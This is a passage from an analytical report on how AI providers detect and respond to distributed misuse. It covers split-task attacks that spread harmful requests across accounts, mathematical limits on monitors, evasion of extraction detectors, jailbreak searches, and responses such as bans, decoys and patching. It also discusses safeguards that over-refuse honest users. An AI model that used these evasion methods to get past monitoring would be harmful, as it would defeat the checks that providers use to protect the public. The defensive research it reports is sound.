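Attack success is the attacker's success rate on the task where the attacker does best. *B* is the average number of matched requests the defender blocks during a campaign. *D* is the sum, over all tasks, of the smallest number of matched requests for any piece of the task.

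In a simple example, a single task has two pieces. Ten honest users ask for the first piece and four ask for the second. The attacker needs both, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking every request for the second piece. This also blocks four honest requests, so *D* is 4. If the defender can block only two honest requests on average, the best rule is to toss a coin once for the whole campaign, then block all requests for the second piece on heads and none on tails. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − 2/4, or 50%. No rule does better, because the attacker's request looks like the four honest ones, so any rule blocks each of them with the same probability as the attacker's.

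Sun and colleagues consider 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one matched request for each piece. The smallest count is 1 for every task, so *D* is 91. Stopping every attack requires blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.93%. At a denial rate of 1%, *B* is 3.65, and attack success is at least 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96.0%.

The 11,393 matched requests that the researchers collected give a similar result. Each piece had between 10 and 53 of them, *D* was 1,998, and stopping every attack would block 17.54% of the honest requests. Ten times as many honest requests for every piece would leave this percentage unchanged, because the number blocked would also grow tenfold. A defender willing to stop only some tasks can choose those whose pieces few honest users need. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way would block 2.23% of honest requests.

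The trade-off that Hooda and colleagues proved for image classifiers comes from imperfect measures of similarity. A better measure wouldn't help here, because the ideal defender already recognizes every piece.

#### When both attackers and honest users retry

Attackers who are blocked can try again, and so can honest users. The limit then becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − *β*/(*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)))

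*R* is the largest number of attempts anyone makes at a piece. *β* is the denial rate, which now also counts honest users' retries. *d* is the same sum of smallest counts as *D*, written as a share of all matched requests before retries. In the worked case, *d* is 91/365, or 0.249. With *β* at 1% and five attempts, the denominator is 0.249 × 4.96, or about 1.24, and attack success is at least 99.2%.

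To withhold a piece, the defender has to block all five attempts. Honest users who want that piece also try five times, so each of them uses up five blocks, and a 1% budget covers only about a fifth as many people. This part of the effect disappears if the provider counts each honest user once. The limit is then max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*) for any number of attempts, where *f* is the share of honest users who never get their answer, and attack success stays at 96.0% when *f* is 1%.

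Retries do more damage when a defense misses some versions of a request, as most real defenses do. The service's responses also help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker sees which requests the service allowed, but the defender doesn't learn whether a block stopped an attacker or a customer.

### Ten policies on 91 programming tasks

Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks to test real defenses, and ran the resulting programs only in an isolated environment. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 met the three conditions, and 91 of those had at least ten matched requests for every piece. The researchers rotated which request for each piece counted as the attacker's, so that a policy couldn't succeed by recognizing one wording.

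The comparison covered ten policies, including one with no defense. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for six of the ten on tasks set aside for the final test, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests, then asking a model to judge each group | 100% | 0% |
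| Asking a model to judge each request with a running summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to known pieces and adding up the pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the limit) |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |

No acceptable policy brought attack success below 97.6%. A further test used 11 families of tasks that the defenses had never seen. With the most matched requests included, attackers succeeded against every acceptable policy at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

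The policy with exact knowledge used the researchers' own list of pieces, which a real service wouldn't have. Because it kept one record for all accounts, it treated strangers who needed different pieces of the same program as a possible attacker. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests, but attackers who spread their requests over new accounts always succeeded. The researchers also calculated that a defender who knows who combines the answers would stop every attack without blocking any honest requests.

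The practical policies in this test were weaker than what a large provider could build. The models that judged requests had only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of the current request, while the typical matched request was over 6,000 characters long. Better judges would recognize pieces more reliably, but even exact recognition required blocking 22.3% of matched requests. The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the judges being weak, but the low scores are little evidence of how well a stronger practical system would do.

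### Why TwinGate did better in its own tests

*TwinGate*, which shares two authors with the later study, had reported much better results four months earlier. Its system doesn't need to know which account sent a request. It works as follows:

1. Compute two embeddings of each request. The first represents what the text literally means. The second comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects.
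2. If the first embedding nearly matches an earlier request's, repeat the earlier decision. This keeps the system from blocking a common harmless question just because many people ask it.
3. Otherwise, block the request if its second embedding is close to that of any earlier request.
4. Store both embeddings and the decision.

The monitor blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks that weren't in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still wrongly block 200,000 of them.

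The system cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, a larger reduction than the 76% figure would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's many failed attempts, which the system stored, making later pieces of the same task easier to recognize. A provider that discards refused requests would lose this advantage. Adaptive attackers, including some with a complete copy of the detector, succeeded at most 18% of the time.

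The system needs a lot of memory. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory held about 6 million requests, and a service with 100 million requests a day would receive that many in less than an hour and a half. But in a test with pieces spaced as far apart as possible, the system still performed well when it could store only a quarter of the traffic.

Sun and colleagues found no useful setting for the same system. Settings that met only the limit on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. Part of the problem was that their adaptation initially read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. After they corrected this, nearly every request looked almost identical to some earlier one, and the system still couldn't block attacks within the limits.

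The choice of honest requests probably explains more of the difference. *TwinGate* took its harmful tasks from safety benchmarks and its honest requests from general collections of instructions. Many of the honest requests therefore had little to do with the attacks. In the later study, honest users wanted the same functionality as the attacker.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports success. Its monitor groups related activity across accounts, and once a group is large enough, a language model reads the conversations together and decides whether they form a campaign. The monitor found attacks hidden in a large volume of harmless conversations with coding agents. Sun and colleagues adapted this design for the third policy in their table, which blocked nothing. To judge from either result how such a monitor would perform on its own service, a provider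 would need to measure how often its honest users need the same things as an attacker.

### When the limit weakens

The limit is much weaker if the service can recognize honest users over time. Suppose all matched requests for a piece come from one established customer, while the attacker uses new accounts. The defender can choose one necessary piece per task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. This blocks one honest request per task, or 91 of the 11,393 (0.80%), and stops every attacker who gets only one attempt.

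The table applies the retry formula to the collected requests at a denial rate of 1%. Honest users look as unfamiliar to the service as the attacker does in the middle column, while the service recognizes honest users in the last column.

| Attempts per piece | Attack success, honest users unfamiliar | Attack success, honest users recognizable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 37.1% |
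| 5 | 98.9% | 74.8% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 92.1% |

If the provider counted each honest user once, however often they retried, every row would match the first.

Most services probably fall between the two columns. Sun and colleagues simulated many ways of dividing honest users among accounts and tested a rule that blocks requests from unfamiliar accounts. With one attempt and a 1% denial rate, median attack success was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%. What a provider can achieve therefore depends heavily on its record of returning customers.

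The last column also shows what a provider gains by making it harder to retry with a new account. If this limited attackers to one attempt, the defender could stop them all, but with two attempts more than a third of attacks would succeed. The theorem doesn't include this barrier and lets attackers use all their attempts. A fee or an identity check would also burden honest newcomers, and some of them would leave.

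A high denial rate may also be acceptable if few people make matched requests. On the unfamiliar tasks, the policy with exact knowledge stopped every attack by blocking 25.5% of matched requests. In one of the researchers' traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of honest traffic, so this policy would block 0.0155% of all honest requests. On the service with 100 million requests a day, that is about 15,500 blocked requests a day.

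Sun and colleagues object that averaging over unrelated traffic hides how disruptive a policy is. Letting other people's requests through does not help the customers who need the blocked functionality. The 0.061% figure also comes from the design of the test, and nobody has published the corresponding figure for a real service.

### Limits on detecting extraction

The two-worlds argument assumes that the service can't link accounts. For model extraction, a theoretical limit applies even when the monitor sees all of one attacker's requests together.

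In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer studied defenses that look for model extraction by analyzing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model. Karchmer proved that for models equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no such defense can be sound and meet even a basic form of completeness if its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

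The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. The aim is to find a secret string of bits from clues. Each clue lists some randomly chosen positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there, but some clues are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if every clue were right, but no one knows a fast method that works with the errors. Cryptographers have built encryption on this difficulty.

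The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed that, under the same kind of assumption, a client can learn a good approximation of a model from queries that look random to any efficient observer. Someone who watches every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples. The client can use the answers because it has private information that the monitor lacks.

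This result is strong, but it covers only functions of strings of bits, such as decision trees, and neither paper extends it to language models. The queries look like random strings, so they blend in only if honest clients also send inputs that look random. On a chat service, where people write sentences, they would stand out. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions of inputs, but only for functions that depend on very few of the bits.

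The result means that thorough query analysis alone can't guarantee that a provider's monitor would catch every possible extractor. But evading detection can still make extraction less effective in practice. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each simulated campaign, the campaigns that evaded every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did.

### What applies to mapping a safeguard

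The formulas for attack success apply only to split tasks. They assume that honest users need the same answers as the attacker, which is seldom true in a jailbreak search. Few honest people send hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, so a provider can act against that pattern with little harm to honest users. In the formula, *d* would be close to zero, and a defender could stop nearly all attacks at a low denial rate.

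The formulas also assume that a blocked request gives the attacker nothing. That is reasonable when the attacker needs the answer, but someone mapping a decision boundary learns from blocks as well as answers. Against this attacker, the provider has to limit the total number of responses, including blocks, and blocking more requests may not help at all.

The two-worlds argument applies to mapping. If 24 accounts receive ten refusals each, they may belong to one attacker or to 24 customers who kept rephrasing a wrongly blocked question. If the logs would be identical in both cases, no analysis of them can tell which is true. The logs would usually differ, because 24 strangers are unlikely to try 240 different wordings of one forbidden question. But a careful attacker can also explore the boundary of what is blocked with harmless-looking questions that honest users ask too. A provider that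 can't link that attacker's accounts is in much the same position as with a split task.

The imbalance in what each side learns also applies to jailbreak searches, though less completely, because the provider can check some of its own decisions by reading the refused requests. This check doesn't work when each question was reasonable.

Karchmer's theorem applies to mapping in principle, because anyone who maps a classifier's whole boundary has copied the classifier. It would cover a filter that works like a small decision tree on a fixed list of yes-or-no features, if clients could set those features freely. A refusal classifier that reads ordinary text is well outside the theorem's scope, so it is still an open question whether someone could map one without leaving a detectable pattern.

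## Responding without teaching the attacker

A provider that detects a campaign has to respond, and any response the attacker can see is feedback. Attackers can now act on feedback with little effort. In its September report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it, so a new detection no longer slows such a group down the way it used to.

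Every response also reaches some honest users by mistake, and a response that works well against attackers can be very unpleasant for them.

### Less informative refusals

A provider can reveal less in its refusals by hiding risk scores, using the same message for every block, and keeping the delay the same whichever layer blocked the request. This brings each answer closer to the minimum of one bit, which is whether the request was blocked.

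OpenAI's testing suggests that detailed feedback on blocked requests helps attackers. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming companies received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request. OpenAI writes that this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. However, OpenAI does not compare results with and without the feedback, and even with it the companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

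Someone who asks a forbidden biology question learns almost nothing from a refusal labeled "bio", because they could have predicted the label. Knowing which layer refused the request is more useful to an attacker, since it shows them which safeguard to work on. A provider could therefore tell users the policy area and hide the layer. Vague refusals also make attackers harder to detect. Honest users who don't know why the service refused them will probably rephrase and try again, which adds to the refusals the detector counts.

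The most extreme option is to hide the intervention completely, as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable 5's safeguards against frontier model development. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). But no researcher could tell whether they were affected, so all of them had a reason to distrust a poor answer. Anthropic had published the plan in the model's system card, which it revised two days later. According to the revised *Claude Fable 5* card, the safeguard now hands such requests to an Opus model, like the company's other safeguards.

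### Delayed enforcement

Chen and colleagues proposed delaying each ban so that the attacker can't tell which request caused it. A provider can also ban accounts in batches, so that the attacker learns only that something they did in the past few weeks led to the ban.

Waiting also gives the provider more evidence. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of the process, from collecting data to launching a model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it let the campaign continue on purpose.

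The attacker may succeed while the response is delayed. Against Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which had one discovery in 198,000 attempts, another 1,000 attempts would add about a 0.5% chance of success if attempts were independent. Where a search usually succeeds within a dozen attempts, the attacker would find a working jailbreak during the same delay. Delay is also a poor choice against extraction and decomposition attacks, because every answered request brings the attacker closer to the goal.

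When an attacker is searching for a jailbreak, the provider can keep blocking individual requests immediately and delay only the action against the account. Some false alarms will clear up during the wait. But an honest user who still gets banned may have trouble contesting a decision about requests from three weeks earlier.

### Rate limits and rising costs

Suppose a service stops answering an account's questions on a subject for the rest of the day after refusing 20 of them. If nearly all of those 198,000 attempts were refused, an attacker would need 27 years to make them with one account, but only two days with 5,000 accounts. How well rate limits work therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

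The provider can also make each request require more computation from the user. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. The computer receives a string of characters and must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with a required number of binary zeros. The only known method is to try one ending after another. With *k* zeros, this takes 2^*k* tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work.

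The service sets the difficulty of an account's puzzles by estimating how much information the account has drawn from the model, compared with a legitimate user. Ordinary customers get easy puzzles, and everyone gets accurate answers, which is an advantage over defenses that add noise.

The cost to attackers is low, though. If a computer can try ten million endings a second and rents for five cents an hour, an attacker can try 36 billion endings for five cents.

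| Required zeros | Average wait per answer | Cost of 198,000 attempts | Cost of 16 million requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 seconds | $0.29 | $23 |
| 30 | 107 seconds | $295 | $24,000 |

An honest user who wrongly received the harder puzzle would wait almost two minutes for every answer. The jailbreak search would cost an extra $295, but Cunningham and colleagues offered top rewards of at least $25,000 for the same work. The last column uses the number of exchanges in Anthropic's February report on three Chinese companies. Those companies could easily afford the $24,000.

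The puzzle's difficulty is also hard to set. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) points out that the method needs a model of normal use. The paper concerns general-purpose models that turn images into lists of numbers. Almost any query to such a model might be legitimate, and the same is true of a chatbot. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts can look normal on each and get the easy puzzle every time.

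### Account restrictions and bans

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes a range of responses to accounts that reach its risk thresholds. Such an account may first go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human. Repeated attempts count as evidence. In biology, they can be attempts to get practical help that crosses OpenAI's policy, and in cybersecurity, attempts to chain exploits together or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. OpenAI may then:

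- monitor the account more closely
- block more of its requests
- ask the user to apply for approved access
- remove access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities
- suspend or ban the account

OpenAI can block more requests from high-risk accounts by switching them to a stricter refusal boundary that it trained into the model. In cybersecurity, this boundary refuses most requests that could serve either defense or attack, while the standard one usually allows them. The switch also means that some of what the attacker has learned about the standard boundary no longer applies. However, an attacker with a second, unflagged account could notice the difference and conclude that the first account is under suspicion. OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.977 for the stricter boundary in biology, but not how many honest requests it refuses.

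Google (2026) describes its approach more generally, saying that it combines automated systems with human review to detect misuse. Its terms for the Gemini apps, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Terms of Service*, forbid "trying to work around safety measures", so even a failed attempt is a violation. ConductAtlas adds that such a violation can lead to suspension or termination.

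Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares this with the figures Anthropic reported for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025. The late 2025 figure is the one cited in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
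| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The share of bans overturned, 0.4% (42,000), isn't the error rate, because more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If all the bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The totals also include bans unrelated to probing, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported country, and don't show how many were for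 probing.

Bans fail against attackers who can replace their accounts, as the distillation campaigns did. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI statement, says that OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Both measures depend on linking the accounts to the same user.

A ban can also penalize the wrong party. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Cutting off the key would have stopped them, but a lasting ban would have punished the company they stole it from. A similar problem arises when one customer's application serves thousands of people. Anthropic ties its warnings to violations across a customer's entire API account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user,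 so it can act against one person and leave the application running.

### Identity checks and approved access

When a service can't connect an attacker's accounts, Sun and colleagues recommend reliable identity links or a cost for each new identity. In April 2025, OpenAI began offering identity checks for organizations that use its API. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), Gartner analyst Avivah Litan called the checks a "baby step" and warned that relying on them would give a false sense of security.

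Identity checks are more useful when they also benefit honest professionals. OpenAI, for example, gives approved security workers a more permissive version of its models through Daybreak Blue. The table shows how many test tasks GPT-6 Astra completed.

| Type of task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

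Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, so approval doesn't remove the safeguards. The first column shows what a legitimate security researcher loses without approval. Approval also helps with detection, because once most professionals have it, repeated exploit requests from unapproved accounts are stronger evidence of an attack.

Attackers then have a reason to pose as professionals or steal their accounts. Anthropic found that fraudsters exploited programs for education, security research and startups the most, and tightened its checks on those programs. OpenAI also plans for stolen trusted identities. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual members need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds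 that applicants must show government ID, and that members without a key return to standard access.

These checks exclude some of the people they should admit. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing the ID check and still being turned down. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher writes that Anthropic's equivalent program had approved them instantly. This is one person's account, but it shows why an approval program needs its own appeal process.

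### Decoy answers

Network defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s. A honeypot is a decoy computer meant to attract attackers so that defenders can study them without risk to real systems. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots and language models, decoys also slow attackers down. An attacker who suspects a decoy has to check whether the system is real before using a valuable secret technique, and may try known attacks first.

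*HoneyTrap* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by using several language models with different roles. One writes long, technical and deliberately vague answers, so the attacker appears close to success but receives nothing useful. Another monitors the other models and adjusts the deception.

A convincing decoy answer makes the attacker's feedback unreliable, which a plain refusal can't do. The attacker can no longer treat an answer as proof that a prompt worked and has to check its content, which takes more requests or expert knowledge. However, attackers can test for decoys by asking something they already know the answer to. Scripts that recognize common network honeypots already exist, and similar scripts could be written to recognize language model decoys.

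The main objection to decoys is that an honest user who receives one by mistake may believe it, whereas a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If a nurse asks about a dangerous drug combination and gets a confident but empty answer, the harm could be far greater than that of a wrongful refusal. Evaluation teams would also publish incorrect results if they mistook decoys for the model's real answers. A provider would need to be nearly certain that a user is an attacker before using decoys, and by then it would usually have enough evidence to suspend the account, which doesn't risk misleading anyone.

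### Patching the safeguard from observed attempts

The responses above act on the attacker. A provider can also repair the weakness that the attacker found. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defense could learn from very few examples:

1. Observe one or more successful jailbreaks of each type.
2. Have a language model write variations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 for each type and called this jailbreak proliferation.
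3. Adapt the defense using these variations and a set of harmless prompts.
4. Test it on new jailbreaks of the same type, and on altered versions that it hasn't seen.

They compared five ways to adapt the defense, using six types of jailbreak and three target models. Retraining the classifier that checks requests worked best. With one example of each type, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same types and more than 15 for the altered versions. An attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work less than 0.25% of the time in the first case and less than 4% in the second. Filters that look for fixed text patterns also did well on the same types, but much worse on altered versions. Generating more variations of each example greatly improved the retrained classifier.

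All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, though retraining increased these refusals only slightly. Retraining may have done well partly because of how it was tested, since the classifier had probably never seen WildChat prompts before the researchers retrained it on some.

Patching reveals little to the attacker, who sees only that a prompt has stopped working. If the provider releases patches on a fixed schedule, the attacker can't tell which attempt alerted the provider. But the method works only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognize harmful answers after sending them, which is too late if a single answer can do serious damage. A log of failed attempts might provide earlier examples, such as requests that passed the input classifier before the output classifier stopped the answer. The study didn't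 test these.

Later work supports the case for updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three types of jailbreak that it hadn't seen in training. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), Anthropic and others have put Rapid Response into production, but attackers can corrupt the update process, so a provider has to check what it trains on.

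Outside testers can also find weaknesses before attackers do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test when its classifiers were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

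### People flagged by mistake

Some honest users look like attackers because of their work. A security researcher may ask for working exploits, and an evaluation team may send one forbidden question in many wordings to see whether any gets through, which looks like a jailbreak search in the logs. Providers give selected testers separate access, as OpenAI did for SecureBio and the four red-teaming companies. An independent researcher without an agreement has no protection and may be breaking the terms of service.

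Many more people ask an ordinary question that a classifier misjudges. Anthropic admitted on its launch page for Fable 5 that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Stricter safeguards can also cause more accounts to be flagged by mistake. In SecureBio's tests of biology safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. On prompts like those in the test, a biologist who sent 50 harmless requests per session would go from one wrongful refusal every two sessions to more than two per session. A provider that flags accounts for exceeding a limit on refusals would flag far more biologists if it kept its old limit.

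#### Human review

A person who reads the requests can often tell a biologist from an attacker when counting the requests isn't enough. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context. They work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and a duty of confidentiality.

Reviewing bans takes a lot of staff. At five minutes per case, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in half a year would occupy about 32 full-time reviewers. Checking all 11.4 million bans before they take effect would occupy more than 900. A provider could reserve advance review for organizations, where one mistake affects many people, and for accounts with a long payment history or professional use. Mass-produced accounts that share a stolen card hardly need it.

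#### Notice and appeal

A warning does little harm to an honest user and gives them a chance to explain. It also alerts the attacker, who may move to another account before the provider has linked the first one to anything. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to violate its policy, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives an email address for those who disagree. Banned users can log in to appeal and delete their accounts, and they can export their data, sometimes with restrictions. A member of a suspended organization can request a review.

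The page also warns that replies are taking longer than usual. A correct decision that takes three weeks may hurt a company that depends on the service almost as much as a wrong one. A provider can limit the damage by restricting only the subject in question during the appeal.

### Logs, privacy and sharing

A defense that compares requests has to store them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that customers must allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days to use Fable. An attacker who sends one request every two months would leave at most one in a 30-day log. Longer retention would catch slower campaigns, but it would expose more of everyone's conversations to staff, courts and thieves.

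Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. Its card acknowledges that this limits a related system, which watches for misbehavior by the model itself. When requests carry no lasting identifier, that system can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation, and OpenAI can't always explain why it stopped a request.

Comparing accounts reveals more than reading each separately. A person may keep a work account and a private one, and ask the private one about an illness or a divorce. Linking the two to count refusals also links the illness to the employer. To reduce the exposure, a provider can:

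- keep long-term records only of refused and borderline requests, which at a 2% refusal rate would be a small fraction of traffic
- store hashed fingerprints in place of text where near-copies are all it needs to find
- let reviewers see names only after they have judged the requests

A provider that retained only refused requests would miss most of a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a task into smaller requests. A provider worried about these attacks has to either retain more data or accept less protection.

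The same trade-off applies between companies. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Indicators such as network addresses reveal much less than conversations. But if every company bans an account because another one did, a single mistake can shut someone out of the whole industry, with no obvious way to appeal. Two companies can also judge the same person differently, as happened with the researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI rejected. A company that receives an indicator should therefore look more closely at its own evidence, and the sender should withdraw the indicator when an appeal succeeds.

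### Secrecy and due process

Providers have good reason to keep detection rules secret, because an attacker who knows that the limit is 20 refusals a day will stop at 19. OpenAI's card gives no numerical thresholds for enforcement. It is a public summary of an internal report that contains further details, some of which could help attackers.

The first argument for due process is that most flagged users may be innocent. In the earlier example with a 0.01% false-positive rate, 92% of the alarms were false. People can't defend themselves against an accusation they haven't heard, and a provider that never explains its decisions won't learn about its mistakes. Secret rules also prevent outsiders from checking whether the provider treats some groups, such as people who write in a second language, worse than others.

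The disagreement depends largely on how much an attacker can learn from an explanation. Telling a banned user which of eight policy areas was involved reveals at most three bits of information, and an attacker who was working on one subject already knew the answer. An attacker with 24,000 accounts can also discover a fixed limit by experiment, so keeping it secret only delays this. But the features a classifier uses and the signals that link accounts take much longer to discover, and an attacker who knows them can easily avoid them.

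A reasonable compromise is to publish which conduct is forbidden, what the provider may do about it and how to appeal. A banned user should also be told the policy area and approximate dates of the violation, and someone who wasn't involved in the ban should decide the appeal. The provider can keep the exact limits and the signals it uses to link accounts secret, as long as independent auditors can examine them and the error rates. The drawback is that an innocent user couldn't challenge a mistaken link between accounts, so the auditors would have to check a sample of those links on users' behalf.

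### One account at three levels of confidence

Suppose an account receives a series of refusals for biology questions. If the user is an attacker, a response prevents an amount of harm *B*. If the user is honest, the response does an amount of harm *C*. With *q* as the probability of an attacker, the response does more good than harm when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

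Suppose stricter refusals in biology prevent ten times as much harm when they are right as they cause when they are wrong. The provider should then use them when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a permanent ban adds little further protection and does 20 times as much harm when it is wrong as it prevents when it is right, the provider should use it only when *q* is above 20/21, or about 95%.

The probabilities come from the illustration with clustered refusals, which started from odds of 1 to 100,000 and multiplied them by 30 for the first refusal and by 1.6 for each further refusal in a row.

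| Refusals in a row | Probability of an attacker | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1.3% | Closer monitoring that the user can't see |
| 19 | 59% | Stricter refusals in biology, and human review |
| 27 | 98% | Temporary suspension, and a ban only if a reviewer agrees |

A user who has been refused nine times is still almost certainly honest. The provider keeps blocking individual requests as usual. It also shows every user with repeated refusals the same message about how professionals can apply for access, so an attacker learns nothing from receiving it.

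After 19 refused requests, the stricter boundary applies only to biology, so an honest customer can continue with other work. A reviewer reads the refused requests and checks whether they are versions of one dangerous question or a student's attempts to get help with an assignment. If the requests look harmless, the provider lifts the restriction and uses them to correct the classifier.

After 27, the calculation passes the threshold for a ban, but it compared an attacker only with an ordinary customer. A safety researcher or a faulty program that keeps resending a refused request would produce the same refusals, so the reviewer has to rule these out before a ban. Suspending the account in the meantime stops the attempts and, if mistaken, does much less harm than a ban. If the reviewer confirms the attack, the provider bans the account, names the policy area, offers an appeal to a different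 reviewer, and searches for linked accounts before the attacker can move to them.

The thresholds depend on how much harm an attacker could do. If a single answer could help someone cause an epidemic, a correct ban might prevent as much harm as a wrongful one causes, or far more. If the two harms are equal, the threshold falls to 50%, and the account with 19 refusals would be above it.

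## Testing whether the detection works

The refusal limits in the previous example were based on invented refusal rates. A provider has to measure the real rates on its own service, then test whether its detection still works when someone tries to evade it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute considers it important that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it.

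Testing the detection requires a more specific goal than "prevent probing". The goal might be that someone with 50 accounts, $5,000 and full knowledge of the detection rule can't find a working jailbreak within a month, while the service wrongly restricts no more than 100 customers a week.

### Setting up the test

An evaluation can then proceed in this order:

1. State how many accounts the attacker has, how much time and money, and what they know about the defense.
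2. Collect benign traffic from the real service, including honest users who resemble attackers.
3. Fix every threshold before the final test.
4. Let the testers see how the system reacts and change their approach.
5. Report the results for whole campaigns.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It recommends giving testers at least the access, resources and information that such a person would have, including jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. It also recommends excluding testers who own shares in the developer, because they gain if the model launches. A test that simulates a novice shows little about whether the detection would catch a company with 5,000 accounts, so a provider worried about both needs two tests.

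The difficulty of the test depends largely on the benign traffic. If the attacks concern pathogens and the benign requests concern cooking, a detector can pass by recognizing biology. Sun and colleagues prevented this by using matched requests, in which honest users want the same things as the attacker. In a jailbreak search, the nearest equivalents to these users are customers who keep rephrasing a wrongly blocked question and safety researchers who test refusals.

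To avoid tuning their thresholds to the final test, Sun and colleagues divided 82 families of related tasks into four groups. They used 30 families to train the defenses, 20 for the attackers to practice on, 12 to set the thresholds and 20 for the final test. When a threshold blocked too many legitimate requests in the final test, they reported the failure without changing the threshold. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed.

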